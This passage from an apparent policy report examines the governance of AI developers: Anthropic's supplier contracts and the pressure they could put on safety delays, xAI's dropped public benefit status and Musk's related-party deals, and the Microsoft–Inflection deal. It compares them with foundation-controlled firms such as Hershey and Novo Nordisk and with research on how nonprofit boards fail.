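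| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion of spending by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion more, partly dependent on revenue targets |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion bought in the private sale | Leases of computing equipment | Up to $42 billion in notes that cover the rent |
| AMD | $2.5 billion bought in the private sale | Chips | Up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic receives and deploys chips |

Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google the minimum amounts even if it uses less computing. It can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic has also promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033 on similar terms.

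Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic, lends to it and owns shares in it. Anthropic can pay its equipment rent in notes to be repaid later instead of in cash. Rijo writes that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt.

The cloud companies also control much of Anthropic's access to customers. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. They keep a fee on these sales, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that they can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. It also warns that they may put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

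Suppose Anthropic's directors delay a model for three months because of a safety concern, and the lost sales leave the company's revenue below Google's targets. Google could then defer some of the money it had agreed to provide. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments for computing. Those to Amazon and Google average about $2.3 billion a month over the life of the contracts, or roughly $7 billion for three months. Anthropic could use the computing for other work, but it wouldn't have the new model's revenue to help pay for it.

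Anthropic could afford such a delay at present. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale, while about $71 billion of its commitments fell due in the year from September 30, 2026, according to Zinner. It also says it has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets. The pressure would be much greater if the delay lasted a year, or came after the money from the listing ran out.

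### Whether removing votes removes the conflict

Lina Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reports. In Anthropic's defence, nobody on its board works for Amazon or Google, and neither company can vote on directors. With voting shares, they could support directors who promised to buy more computing or to drop a product that competed with theirs. Non-voting shares prevent that and keep a competitor's employees out of confidential board discussions.

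Anthropic still depends on Amazon and Google. A director with no tie to Google, chosen by trustees with no stake in Anthropic, would still have to consider whether a delay might cost the company $10 billion in financing. Recusal cannot help, because every director faces the same problem. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, so they do not make either company a controlling stockholder, and section 144's procedures for deals with controllers would not apply to their contracts with Anthropic.

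Anthropic's dependence on a supplier has little to do with whether that supplier owns shares. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which develops the rival Grok models, did not buy shares in the private sale, but Anthropic has agreed to rent computing capacity from it for about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. After the initial terms end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic might struggle to replace the capacity in that time if other suppliers' chips were already in use.

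None of this shows that a supplier has ever used its contracts to influence a safety decision, and Zinner cautions against assuming that one has. The suppliers also have reasons not to try. If Google weakened Anthropic, it would reduce the value of its stake and might lose a customer that owes it at least $121.3 billion.

Anthropic buys computing power from several competing companies, so it is better protected than OpenAI was when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. If one supplier tried to slow Anthropic down to help its own models, Anthropic could turn to the others, though not quickly. Having several suppliers helps much less when Anthropic's own board wants to slow down, because Amazon, Google, Broadcom and AMD all sell more when Anthropic grows faster. Several of them have also tied their financing to its growth.

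The companies could reduce this pressure by agreeing to suspend revenue and capacity targets while a developer delays a model for safety reasons. Anthropic blacked out the figures for both sets of targets when it published the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how long it could delay a model before its suppliers were entitled to withhold money.

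## xAI and Inflection: public benefit corporations without a separate controlling body

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body above the company that can replace most or all of its directors. xAI and Inflection became public benefit corporations without one. Each stated a public benefit, but only its own directors and shareholders had any say over whether it pursued that benefit. xAI gave up its public benefit status after 14 months, and Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft.

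### What Nevada law required of xAI

Elon Musk's lawyers formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to the Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023). Fan and Nguyen report that Musk was the only director and that Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's personal money, was secretary. xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. That phrase repeats the definition of general public benefit in Nevada's statute almost word for word and contains nothing specific to AI.

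Nevada's statute, *Chapter 78B*, requires directors to consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment. They need not put any of these first unless the company has said that a particular public benefit takes priority. xAI later used gas turbines to help power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. If it had still been a PBC, Musk would have had to consider how the turbines would affect the neighbours' air before starting them, but he could still have used them.

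A Nevada PBC must also send its shareholders a report every year and post it on its website. In the report, the company assesses its own social and environmental performance against a standard written by an independent organisation, but it doesn't have to have the assessment audited. The board must add its opinion on whether the company failed to pursue its purpose, which at xAI would have been Musk's opinion of a company he ran.

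### How xAI dropped the status

xAI ended its PBC status on May 9, 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its public mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* credits CNBC with finding the change in state records.

Under Nevada law, two-thirds of every class of shares must approve ending a company's benefit corporation status, including classes that normally have no vote. Either Musk held that much of each class or other shareholders agreed with him. The requirement gives investors some protection, but they may be glad to lose an obligation that could reduce their returns. On May 26, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion from investors.

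The public did not learn of the change until August 2025, about 15 months after it happened. In the meantime, Fortune (2025) and Fan and Nguyen still described xAI as a PBC, as did xAI's lawyers in a court filing in May 2025. Anyone could have checked the state's records, but few people had a reason to. Missing annual reports might have alerted outsiders, but xAI had been a PBC so briefly that it would have owed at most one.

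### Musk's deals with himself

Musk is also chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, and he bought the social network X, then called Twitter, in 2022. These roles gave him conflicts of interest even before the companies began to merge. Fan and Nguyen write that he sent X and xAI thousands of Nvidia chips reserved for Tesla. Musk said at the time that Tesla had nowhere to install them. But AI chips were scarce, and an executive with no stake in xAI might have asked xAI to pay for Tesla's place in the queue.

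Three larger deals followed:

| Deal | Terms | Who was on both sides | Known independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI and X merge, March 2025 | Paid in shares; xAI valued at $80 billion and X at $33 billion | Musk, who controlled both | None |
| Tesla invests in xAI, January 2026 | About $2 billion for preferred shares | Musk, as Tesla's chief executive and a director, and as head of xAI | Other investors had agreed to the terms; Tesla's shareholders held an advisory vote |
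| SpaceX buys xAI, February 2026 | Paid in shares; xAI valued at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion | Musk; Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director whose firm had invested in xAI | SpaceX's board approved; no independent committee is known |

The merger with X had the weakest safeguards. xAI had no second director to question the price, and neither company was publicly traded, so there was no market price to compare it with. Fan and Nguyen note that many of xAI's funders had ties to Musk's other companies. Investors with shares in both xAI and X were less exposed to an unfair price, because a gain on one would partly offset a loss on the other. xAI did not become a PBC again after the merger.

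Tesla's investment had a better check on price. xAI had signed its agreement with investors in that funding round on December 19, 2025, and Tesla said it joined on the same terms. Whether Tesla should invest at all was a separate question. In a nonbinding vote in November 2025, Tesla shareholders cast about 1.06 billion shares in favour of investing and 916 million against, with more than 470 million abstaining.

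Tesla agreed to invest in xAI about two weeks before SpaceX signed a deal to buy the company. If Musk already expected that purchase, he knew something important about what Tesla was buying, and the public record does not show whether he told Tesla's other directors. ChainCatcher reports that Tesla's xAI shares then became SpaceX shares. This may have been good for Tesla, but it left Tesla with a small stake in a rocket company after its directors had approved an investment in an AI company.

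SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) records that "the sole director of xAI", presumably Musk, found the deal fair to xAI and its stockholders. SpaceX's directors approved it unanimously. The opening statements that describe these approvals mention no committee of independent directors at either company. xAI's investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and employees could choose $75.46 in cash instead.

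The valuations reported by The Next Web (2026) gave xAI's shareholders 20% of the combined company. If xAI had really been worth $150 billion instead of $250 billion, the combined company would have been worth $1.15 trillion, and the 80% held by SpaceX's shareholders would have been worth $920 billion. They would have lost $80 billion to xAI's shareholders. The price therefore mattered a great deal to anyone who owned shares in only one of the companies.

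There was good reason to question SpaceX's purchase of xAI. xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). SpaceX could still have had sound reasons to buy it, such as a plan to run AI data centres in orbit. Directors with no stake in xAI would have been better placed to judge whether such a plan was worth $250 billion.

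Gracias had a second connection to xAI. His firm, Valor Equity Partners, has agreements to lease AI equipment to companies linked to xAI, which oblige those companies to pay more than $20 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, which came to $885 million in 2025 and $857 million in the first two months of 2026. SpaceX's purchase of xAI thus gave Valor's leases the backing of a much stronger company, and Gracias, who founded Valor, sits on SpaceX's board.

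Smaller deals also connect the companies. In 2025, xAI bought $506 million of batteries from Tesla, and SpaceX bought more than 1,000 of Tesla's Cybertrucks for $131 million. SpaceX paid the suggested retail price, so it is easy to check that Tesla did not sell the trucks too cheaply, but it is harder to know whether SpaceX needed that many.

### The Tesla shareholders' suit over xAI

In June 2024, two groups of Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's other directors over xAI. The suits were derivative, meaning that the shareholders sued on Tesla's behalf and any money they won would go to Tesla. The shareholders argued that Tesla was itself an AI company, so Musk should not have founded xAI as a separate business. A director who finds a business opportunity that belongs to the company must normally offer it to the company first.

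According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), the complaints also accuse Musk of hiring Tesla's employees for xAI, diverting Tesla's chips and using its data, and accuse the other directors of failing to supervise him. One complaint calls it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competitor with the board's evident approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024).

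No court has decided whether any of this is true. On June 13, 2024, hours after the second group sued, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas and to require derivative suits to be filed there. Vice Chancellor Bonnie David enforced that rule on April 13, 2026, and dismissed both suits, along with an older one about Musk's sales of Tesla shares. She reasoned that Tesla had announced the rule before any of the suits began and that its shareholders had approved it.

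The shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. If they lose, they may be unable to start again in Texas, which now lets companies restrict derivative suits, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) explains. Under that law, Tesla requires anyone bringing such a suit to hold 3% of its shares, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars.

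Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI after the suits were filed. If the shareholders are right that the opportunity belonged to Tesla, the company paid that money for a small part of a business it should have owned from the start. Because the shareholders are suing for Tesla's benefit rather than the public's, even a complete victory would not restore xAI's public purpose.

### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

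Reid Hoffman, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in 2022. It built Pi, a chatbot meant to be a supportive companion. The company's stated public benefit was broadly to use AI to improve people's well-being and productivity. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, of which around $620 million was for a licence to use Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using and selling the models, but it had lost most of the people who knew how to improve them.

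Hoffman had interests on both sides of the deal. He had been a Microsoft director since 2017, and Microsoft should have wanted to pay as little as possible. He was also a director of Inflection and a partner at Greylock, an Inflection investor that stood to gain from a higher price. A year earlier, he had left OpenAI's board to avoid conflicts like this.

He was open about these connections. When the companies announced the deal, he wrote publicly that Inflection's investors would have a good outcome. But neither company said in its announcement whether he had stayed out of the negotiations or recused himself from any vote. Microsoft's other directors could have approved the payment without him. That would have protected Microsoft's shareholders, but still nobody in the talks would have represented Inflection's public purpose.

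Inflection used the licence fee to pay its investors, which gave them little reason to object to the deal. Those in the first funding round reportedly got back 1.5 times their money, and those in the second 1.1 times. The second figure is hard to take literally, because 1.1 times the $1.3 billion raised in that round is $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. Some of the round may not have been cash, or the figure may have included the value of shares the investors kept.

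Pi stayed online, but Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses under a new chief executive. This did not clearly break its promise, since workplace AI can make people more productive. Suleyman could also argue that he would reach far more people at Microsoft than Inflection ever had. Britain's competition authority reviewed the deal as a merger and cleared it in September 2024, but its role was to protect competition rather than Inflection's stated purpose.

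The directors may have had no better choice. Inflection was competing with much richer companies, and a PBC's directors are allowed to consider investors' losses along with the public benefit. Still, nobody in the negotiations had the job of asking whether some of the $650 million should go towards improving Pi instead of repaying investors.

### Who could have objected, and the case for founder control

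At both companies, the people who could object to dropping or changing the purpose were the ones who stood to gain from doing so. A separate body would have changed that at xAI if, like the OpenAI Foundation, it had to approve any change to the mission. Musk would then have had to explain his decision to that body before May 2024, and the public might have heard about any disagreement. Nevada law allows a company to name in its articles an outsider who may sue if the company neglects its purpose, but xAI is not known to have done so.

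A separate body would have had less power at Inflection. It could not have stopped the staff from leaving, just as OpenAI's directors could not in November 2023. But Microsoft also wanted a licence and a promise not to sue. If a trust had elected Inflection's directors, it could have pressed the directors to ask for something in return, such as money to keep developing Pi.

Musk's defenders can argue that a founder with full control can protect a mission from investors who want faster profits, the same case that can be made for Anthropic's founders. Nevada's statute gives this argument some support, because it requires a PBC's directors to consider whether keeping control unchanged would best serve the company's interests.

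But founder control protects the mission only from people other than the founder. Musk had as much control over xAI as a founder can have when it dropped its PBC status. Inflection's founders could have stayed and kept working on Pi, but two of the three left. Founders may have good reasons for such decisions, but under this arrangement nobody else has the authority to judge those reasons.

A company can strengthen a founder's commitment by making pay depend on it. In January 2026, SpaceX granted Musk a billion shares that he will keep only if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. But he can vote those shares immediately, so he gains the extra control whether or not SpaceX meets those conditions. Two months earlier, xAI, which was no longer a PBC, had granted him a stock award that depended on the company's valuation and on his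 staying in his job.

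## Charities that control companies outside AI

Unlike xAI and Inflection, some companies in other industries have had a separate controlling body for more than a century. In Pennsylvania, a trust for disadvantaged children controls the Hershey chocolate company. In Denmark, foundations control about a quarter of the 100 largest corporations, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Some of these charities share many directors with their companies and others share almost none, so their histories provide evidence about the effects of overlapping boards.

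### The Hershey Trust and its boards

Milton and Catherine Hershey set up a trust in 1909 to found a boarding school, and in 1918 Milton gave it about $60 million of stock in his chocolate company. The trust still controls the company and holds about $23.6 billion in assets, according to *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock* (Tiarsmith, 2026). *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption* (DuVall, 2016) reports that in 2016 the trust owned 30% of the company but had 81% of the votes.

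The same people sit on the boards of the school and the Hershey Trust Company, which manages the school's money. Some of them also hold paid seats on the board of the chocolate company or of Hershey Entertainment and Resorts, which runs the town's amusement park.

Because the school and the trust company share a board, no separate group represents the pupils when the trust company decides how to invest or what to pay its directors. The trustees also have a more personal conflict, because they control most of the votes for the chocolate company's board and can elect one another to well-paid seats there. Having trustees on that board does let the charity learn how its largest investment is doing, which is also one of the benefits of shared directors at OpenAI.

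### The attempted sale of 2002

In July 2002 the trustees announced they were exploring a sale of the company. More than half of the school's wealth was in one stock, and a sale would have let them spread it across other investments. Investors expected a high price, and Hershey's shares jumped from about $62 to $78. But many people in the town feared that a new owner would close factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it could harm the community. In September a county court temporarily barred the trustees from selling, and they abandoned the plan that month.

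The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick studied how Hershey's share price reacted to the trust's attempt to sell the company, and concluded in 2008 that the trust's control made Hershey less efficient. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, reply that Hershey outperformed its industry over the four years around the attempted sale. A company can outperform its industry and still be worth more to another owner, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the trust's control reduced efficiency.

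Overlapping boards do not explain the attempted sale, since the trustees were proposing to give up the power that came with their shares. Fisher's role is more troubling. An attorney general is supposed to protect a charity's purpose, which here was educating children, but Fisher put the town's jobs first and left the school with a riskier investment.

### The golf course, trustees' pay and two settlements

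In 2006 the Hershey Trust paid about $12 million for a golf course. Robert Reese, a former board member, accused the board of financial irregularities in 2011 but later withdrew the charges. The Pennsylvania attorney general's office kept investigating without public hearings, according to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016) reports that the office looked into both the golf course purchase and alleged excessive pay.

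The investigation ended in a 2013 settlement that limited trustees' pay and the number of seats they could hold at related organisations. The state imposed no penalties. Capital Research Center, a conservative research group, quotes a local newspaper's complaint that nobody had explained why the trust spent so much on land the school might never need. LeRoy Zimmerman, who had chaired the trust's board, was a former attorney general of Pennsylvania.

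Three years later, the attorney general's office was investigating whether the trust had kept to the agreement, according to JD Supra's *The Hershey Governance Settlement* (2016). The office asked the board to cut its pay as agreed in 2013 and wanted three trustees who had served more than ten years to leave. According to Capital Research Center, the trustees had meanwhile spent large amounts of the trust's money on legal fights with one another. One dispute concerned Robert Cavanaugh, a trustee who also had a paid seat on the chocolate company's board. Two investigations cleared trustees of breaking the conflict of interest policy, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*.

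The second settlement, in July 2016, was much more specific. The limits in the table come from the attorney general's press release, which FOX43 published as *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016).

| Subject | Limit | What the settlement left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Length of service | Ten years, plus up to one more in exceptional circumstances | Trustees still elect their successors, but must give the attorney general 30 days' notice and disclose candidates' ties to current trustees |
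| Basic pay | $110,000 a year, or $80,000 for a trustee who is also a director of the chocolate or resort company | The companies can pay their own fees on top |
| Seats at the chocolate company | No more than three trustees at once | The trust still votes all its shares |
| Land purchases | 30 days' notice to the attorney general for deals above $250,000 | Trustees still choose what to buy |

Five long-serving trustees, half the board, also had to leave by the end of 2016 or 2017.

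The 2013 limits failed to end the disputes over pay and long service. The 2016 limits had a better chance of ending them because they named people and dates and set amounts that anyone could check. No third settlement appears to have followed, which is some evidence that they worked. But the 2016 agreement left the school and the trust company with a single board, and $110,000 is a lot to pay for part-time work at a children's charity. Directors of Danish foundations that control companies earned a little over $13,000 a year on average in the 2000s, though most of those foundations were far smaller.

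### How Danish foundations relate to their companies

Danish founders have often left their companies to a foundation instead of to heirs or outside investors. The foundation's board usually chooses its own successors. The Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882, is an exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its whole board.

A typical charter makes the company's continued success the foundation's main purpose and gives surplus profits to charity. At Hershey, by contrast, the company exists to pay for the school.

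Danish law allows people to sit on the boards of both a foundation and the company it controls. A state regulator checks that foundations obey the law and their charters, but it cannot overrule business decisions and may replace directors only for gross violations. Foundations must disclose in their audited accounts any deals in which directors have a conflict of interest.

Since 2014, foundations have also had to follow a set of governance recommendations or explain why they do not. One recommendation is that most of a foundation's directors should not also be directors or executives of its subsidiary, unless the subsidiary is a wholly owned holding company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Recommendations on Foundation Governance* (2024) gives the foundation's response to each recommendation. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company it controls, so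 under these rules it would have to explain why it does not follow the recommendation.

The Danish recommendations also define independence. Directors do not count as independent if they have served on the board for more than 12 years, were executives of the foundation or a major subsidiary in the past three years, or had a significant business relationship with the group in the past year, including as a customer or supplier. Outsiders can check a Danish director against this published list, whereas OpenAI Group's board decides for itself which ties matter. A 2025 revision clarified that at least a third of directors should be independent, according to *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025), which reports 85% overall compliance with the recommendations in 2024.

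Denmark once required overlapping boards at some banks. After a 1988 law, 17 savings associations became companies controlled by foundations, and more than half of each foundation's directors had to sit on the bank's board too. Only six of the 17 banks still existed in 2009. Several had failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and poor supervision by the foundations was partly blamed. The legislature dropped the requirement in 2011. It is unclear how much the overlap contributed to the failures, since many banks with ordinary owners also failed in 2008.

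### Hansmann and Thomsen on managerial distance

Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School studied whether greater separation between a foundation and the company it controls is associated with better results. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) defines "managerial distance" as roughly how far a foundation's board stays out of running its company and judges it from the outside. The 2018 version of the study covers 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, each with a foundation that held more than half the votes.

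A company scored one point for each of these features:

- No more than two people sat on both boards.
- Outside investors owned some of the company, but its shares did not trade publicly.
- The company's shares traded on a stock exchange.
- The foundation owned more than one company.
- The foundation's office had a different address from the company's.
- The foundation's charter gave it a general charitable purpose.

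The highest possible score was five, because a company could not be both privately held and listed.

Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% a year on their assets, compared with 3.8% for the others. After Hansmann and Thomsen adjusted for size, age, industry and year, each extra point on the full score was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average return of 5%. Companies with higher scores also changed chief executives more often, particularly when profits were low, although the data did not separate dismissals from retirements.

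Returns were highest when some of the foundation's directors, usually one or two and no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. Companies with no overlap between the boards did worse than average, perhaps because the foundation's directors knew too little about the business. But while 39% of the companies had complete overlap, only 7% had none, so this finding rests on very few cases.

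Greater distance may not have caused the higher profits. Profits make it easier for a company to list its shares and for its foundation to buy a second business or pay for its own office, all of which raise the score. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 of the companies. Companies with high scores that year tended to have high profits five to ten years later, but high profits in 1998 did not predict high scores. This makes it less likely that profits raised the scores, though a single year's profit is an unreliable measure.

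The test cannot rule out a third cause, such as a capable foundation board that both keeps its distance and chooses good managers. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, they found no significant effect, but the scores changed so little that this comparison was unlikely to detect one. Board separation was only weakly significant when they tested it apart from the combined score.

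The study also measures profit, which limits its relevance to AI. Its theory is that directors who are separate from the company behave more like owners and push it to earn more, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors may need to accept lower profits for safety. Separation could help with this too, because it makes managers easier to question or replace, but the Danish figures cannot show whether it does.

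About a third of the foundations had their own chief executive, and those foundations' companies were less profitable than others with similar scores. One possible reason is that a foundation chief executive who works full time on the company's affairs comes to identify with the company. This is a reason for caution about Not For Private Gain's proposal that the OpenAI Foundation hire an independent chief executive, but not a strong objection, because lower profits could also mean that the foundation was holding the company to other goals.

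### Later studies of foundation ownership

Later research has mostly compared foundation-owned companies with other companies. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, used data on listed companies in more than 40 countries from 2001 to 2020. They found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable than similar companies with conventional owners, and that the market valued them more highly. They do not conclude that foundation ownership is better in general, because founders choose it for reasons that are hard to measure. The Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations helped fund the work, so it would be valuable for researchers without such funding to confirm the findings.

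Schröder also co-wrote a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings, according to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*. These ratings are closer to a public purpose than profit is, but they do not show whether a board would give up a profitable product to prevent harm.

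Foundation-owned companies also borrow less, survive longer and replace their managers less often than other companies, according to a paper co-written by Thomsen. Stability helps a company make long-term investments, but it can also protect managers who are doing badly.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces the company's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 that a controlling charity can act quickly. Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk Brings Back Former CEO To Lead Board* reports that the Foundation has 77% of the votes at Novo Nordisk through a holding company, Novo Holdings. In March 2024, the Foundation listed only one of its directors, an employee representative, as also sitting on Novo Nordisk's board. With so little overlap, the two boards could reach different conclusions about the company.

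By autumn 2025, Novo Nordisk had a new chief executive and was trying to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy. The company's board wanted to add a few people with new skills, while the Foundation wanted a much larger change. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the board and the Foundation had failed to agree. The chair, the vice chair and five other directors left at a shareholders' meeting on November 14, and four of the Foundation's candidates joined the board. A fifth candidate had withdrawn shortly before the vote.

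Some large investors objected but could not change the result. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund, voted against the candidates, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair*. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, Novo Nordisk's staff did not threaten to leave together. A mass departure would have been a weaker threat anyway, because a drug company keeps its patents and factories when its scientists leave.

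The Foundation replaced the directors within 24 days, partly because it had candidates ready. Anthropic's Trust still had not filled Jay Kreps's seat more than four months after he resigned.

But by using its control, the Foundation became less independent of the company. The new chair of Novo Nordisk was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who also chairs the Foundation and was the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. As the Foundation's chair, he will have to judge his own work at the company if it does badly. Just after the vote, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders were independent, and the company planned to have at least four by March 2026, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

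BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* reports that Sørensen told investors that chairing both the foundation and the company was not the "governance that we want for the future" and that he intended to stay for two or three years. Shareholders re-elected him in March 2026. The overlap is small enough to meet the Danish recommendation, which counts seats, but a person who chairs both boards has far more influence than an ordinary member of both.

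The dispute was about how to run a struggling business, and a successful change would make the Foundation richer. The case is therefore good evidence that a foundation can replace a company's board, but not that it would if the change cost it money.

### What applies to companies that need outside capital

Charities control Hershey and Novo Nordisk, although other investors own most of each company. A charity can therefore keep legal control of a company that raises money from outsiders.

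Dependence on outside money can make a charity's control of a company harder to use. Foundation-owned companies generally borrow little and can raise only limited new equity, so they grow mainly by reinvesting their profits. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on outside money, so a controlling body that delayed a model for a year might keep all its votes but leave the company short of cash. The long survival of Denmark's foundation-owned companies is weak evidence of how a board would behave under that pressure.

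The evidence on stock market listings is mixed. Schröder and Thomsen found that unlisted foundation-owned companies invested more and were more profitable than listed ones, which may mean that outside shareholders push for quick results. In the older Danish study, listed companies earned more, but listing had no clear effect once the researchers separated it from the rest of the score. Neither study included companies that had to keep raising as much money as AI developers do.

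Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that Danish foundation directors work hard for modest pay because they see themselves as heirs to a successful founder, who is usually long dead. Anthropic's founders are still alive and run the company, so its trustees cannot simply carry out the founders' wishes and may have to oppose them.

Overlap is also less dangerous when a foundation's main purpose is to preserve its company, as in much of Denmark, because the directors' two duties rarely conflict. Hershey's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors serve purposes that could require them to sell or restrain the company, which is a reason to allow less overlap at OpenAI than the Danish recommendation does. Hershey's limit of three shared directors would leave the OpenAI Foundation with eight who don't sit on the company's board, and three people are enough to keep the others informed.

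## Research on how nonprofit boards fail

Nobody owns a charity, so nobody loses their own money when its managers do badly, and someone other than an owner must have a reason to monitor them. Most charities don't control a company, but their boards share this problem with Hershey's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors. Economists have argued since around 1980 about who that monitor could be, and surveys and tax returns now provide some evidence.

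### Why a ban on profits might earn trust

Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that nonprofits exist because of "contract failure". Some buyers and donors can't judge what they are paying for, so an ordinary contract doesn't protect them. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the examples of nursing care and famine relief in a foreign country. A company could quietly provide less and pass the savings to its owners. A nonprofit isn't allowed to distribute profits, so its managers have less reason to cheat.

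The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned this idea into a formal model in 2001. Suppose a manager can save $100 by secretly cutting quality, but the guilt and the risk to their reputation would be as bad as losing $60. A manager who owns the company would keep the full $100, so they would cheat. A nonprofit manager can enjoy the money only indirectly, perhaps through a nicer office or shorter hours. If those perks are worth $40 to them, cheating is not worthwhile.

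The theory can also fail in this example. If the nonprofit's manager would suffer only $30 worth of guilt and risk, perhaps because nobody is checking, that manager cheats too. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) objects to comparing one manager's gain from cheating with the other's, and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an early reply to Hansmann, accepts that contract failure partly explains nonprofits that serve donors, but not those that serve customers. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) still call contract failure the leading economic theory of nonprofits. But it seems a poor explanation for one of their own examples, AAA, a group of motor clubs with more than 59 million members, because a stranded driver can easily tell whether the tow truck came.

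AI safety fits Hansmann's description better than roadside assistance does. A customer can judge whether a chatbot writes good code but not whether its developer skipped a safety test, and many of the people at risk are not customers. However, the ban on distributing profits covers only the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group can pay its investors, and its employees own shares, so the people who run the tests may gain from a faster release. The Foundation has no owners, but this protects the public only if its board supervises OpenAI Group.

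### What replaces owners

A listed company's shareholders can sell their shares, and a buyer who thinks the managers are doing badly can take the company over. Nobody can buy a charity in this way. In 1983, Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that organisations can protect themselves by dividing decisions between managers, who propose plans and carry them out, and a board, which approves the plans and checks the results. They observed that charities usually give few managers a vote on the board, which keeps the two roles separate.

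By the standard that overseers should not check decisions they helped to make, Anthropic's Trust is well designed because no trustee manages the company, but the OpenAI Foundation is not, because it has directors who also sit on the company's board.

In a 2003 introduction to a book on nonprofit governance, Glaeser argued that organisations without owners tend to drift towards the interests of their most valuable staff, such as the doctors at a hospital or the professors at a university. These people are hard to replace, and directors with no money at stake have little reason to oppose them. OpenAI's researchers were in this position in November 2023, and they also owned shares.

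The law professor Melanie Leslie attributes many board failures to groupthink, in which directors unintentionally put loyalty to one another ahead of the charity and stop noticing conflicts of interest. These mistakes can last because, according to a Jotwell review of Leslie's work, nonprofit boards have "no principal readily available to monitor, and no market to correct". A company whose directors make such mistakes may eventually lose customers or investors, but a charity's donors may never find out.

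### Wrongdoing that reached the newspapers

*Wrongdoing Officers and Directors of Charities* (Kosaras and Fremont-Smith, 2003) collected newspaper reports of alleged wrongdoing by charities' leaders between 1995 and 2002. Of the 152 incidents it found, 104 involved alleged crimes and 54 involved breaches of duty, such as self-dealing, neglect of the charity's mission or careless management of its assets. Six involved both. Fremont-Smith told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that lax oversight had contributed to much of the fraud.

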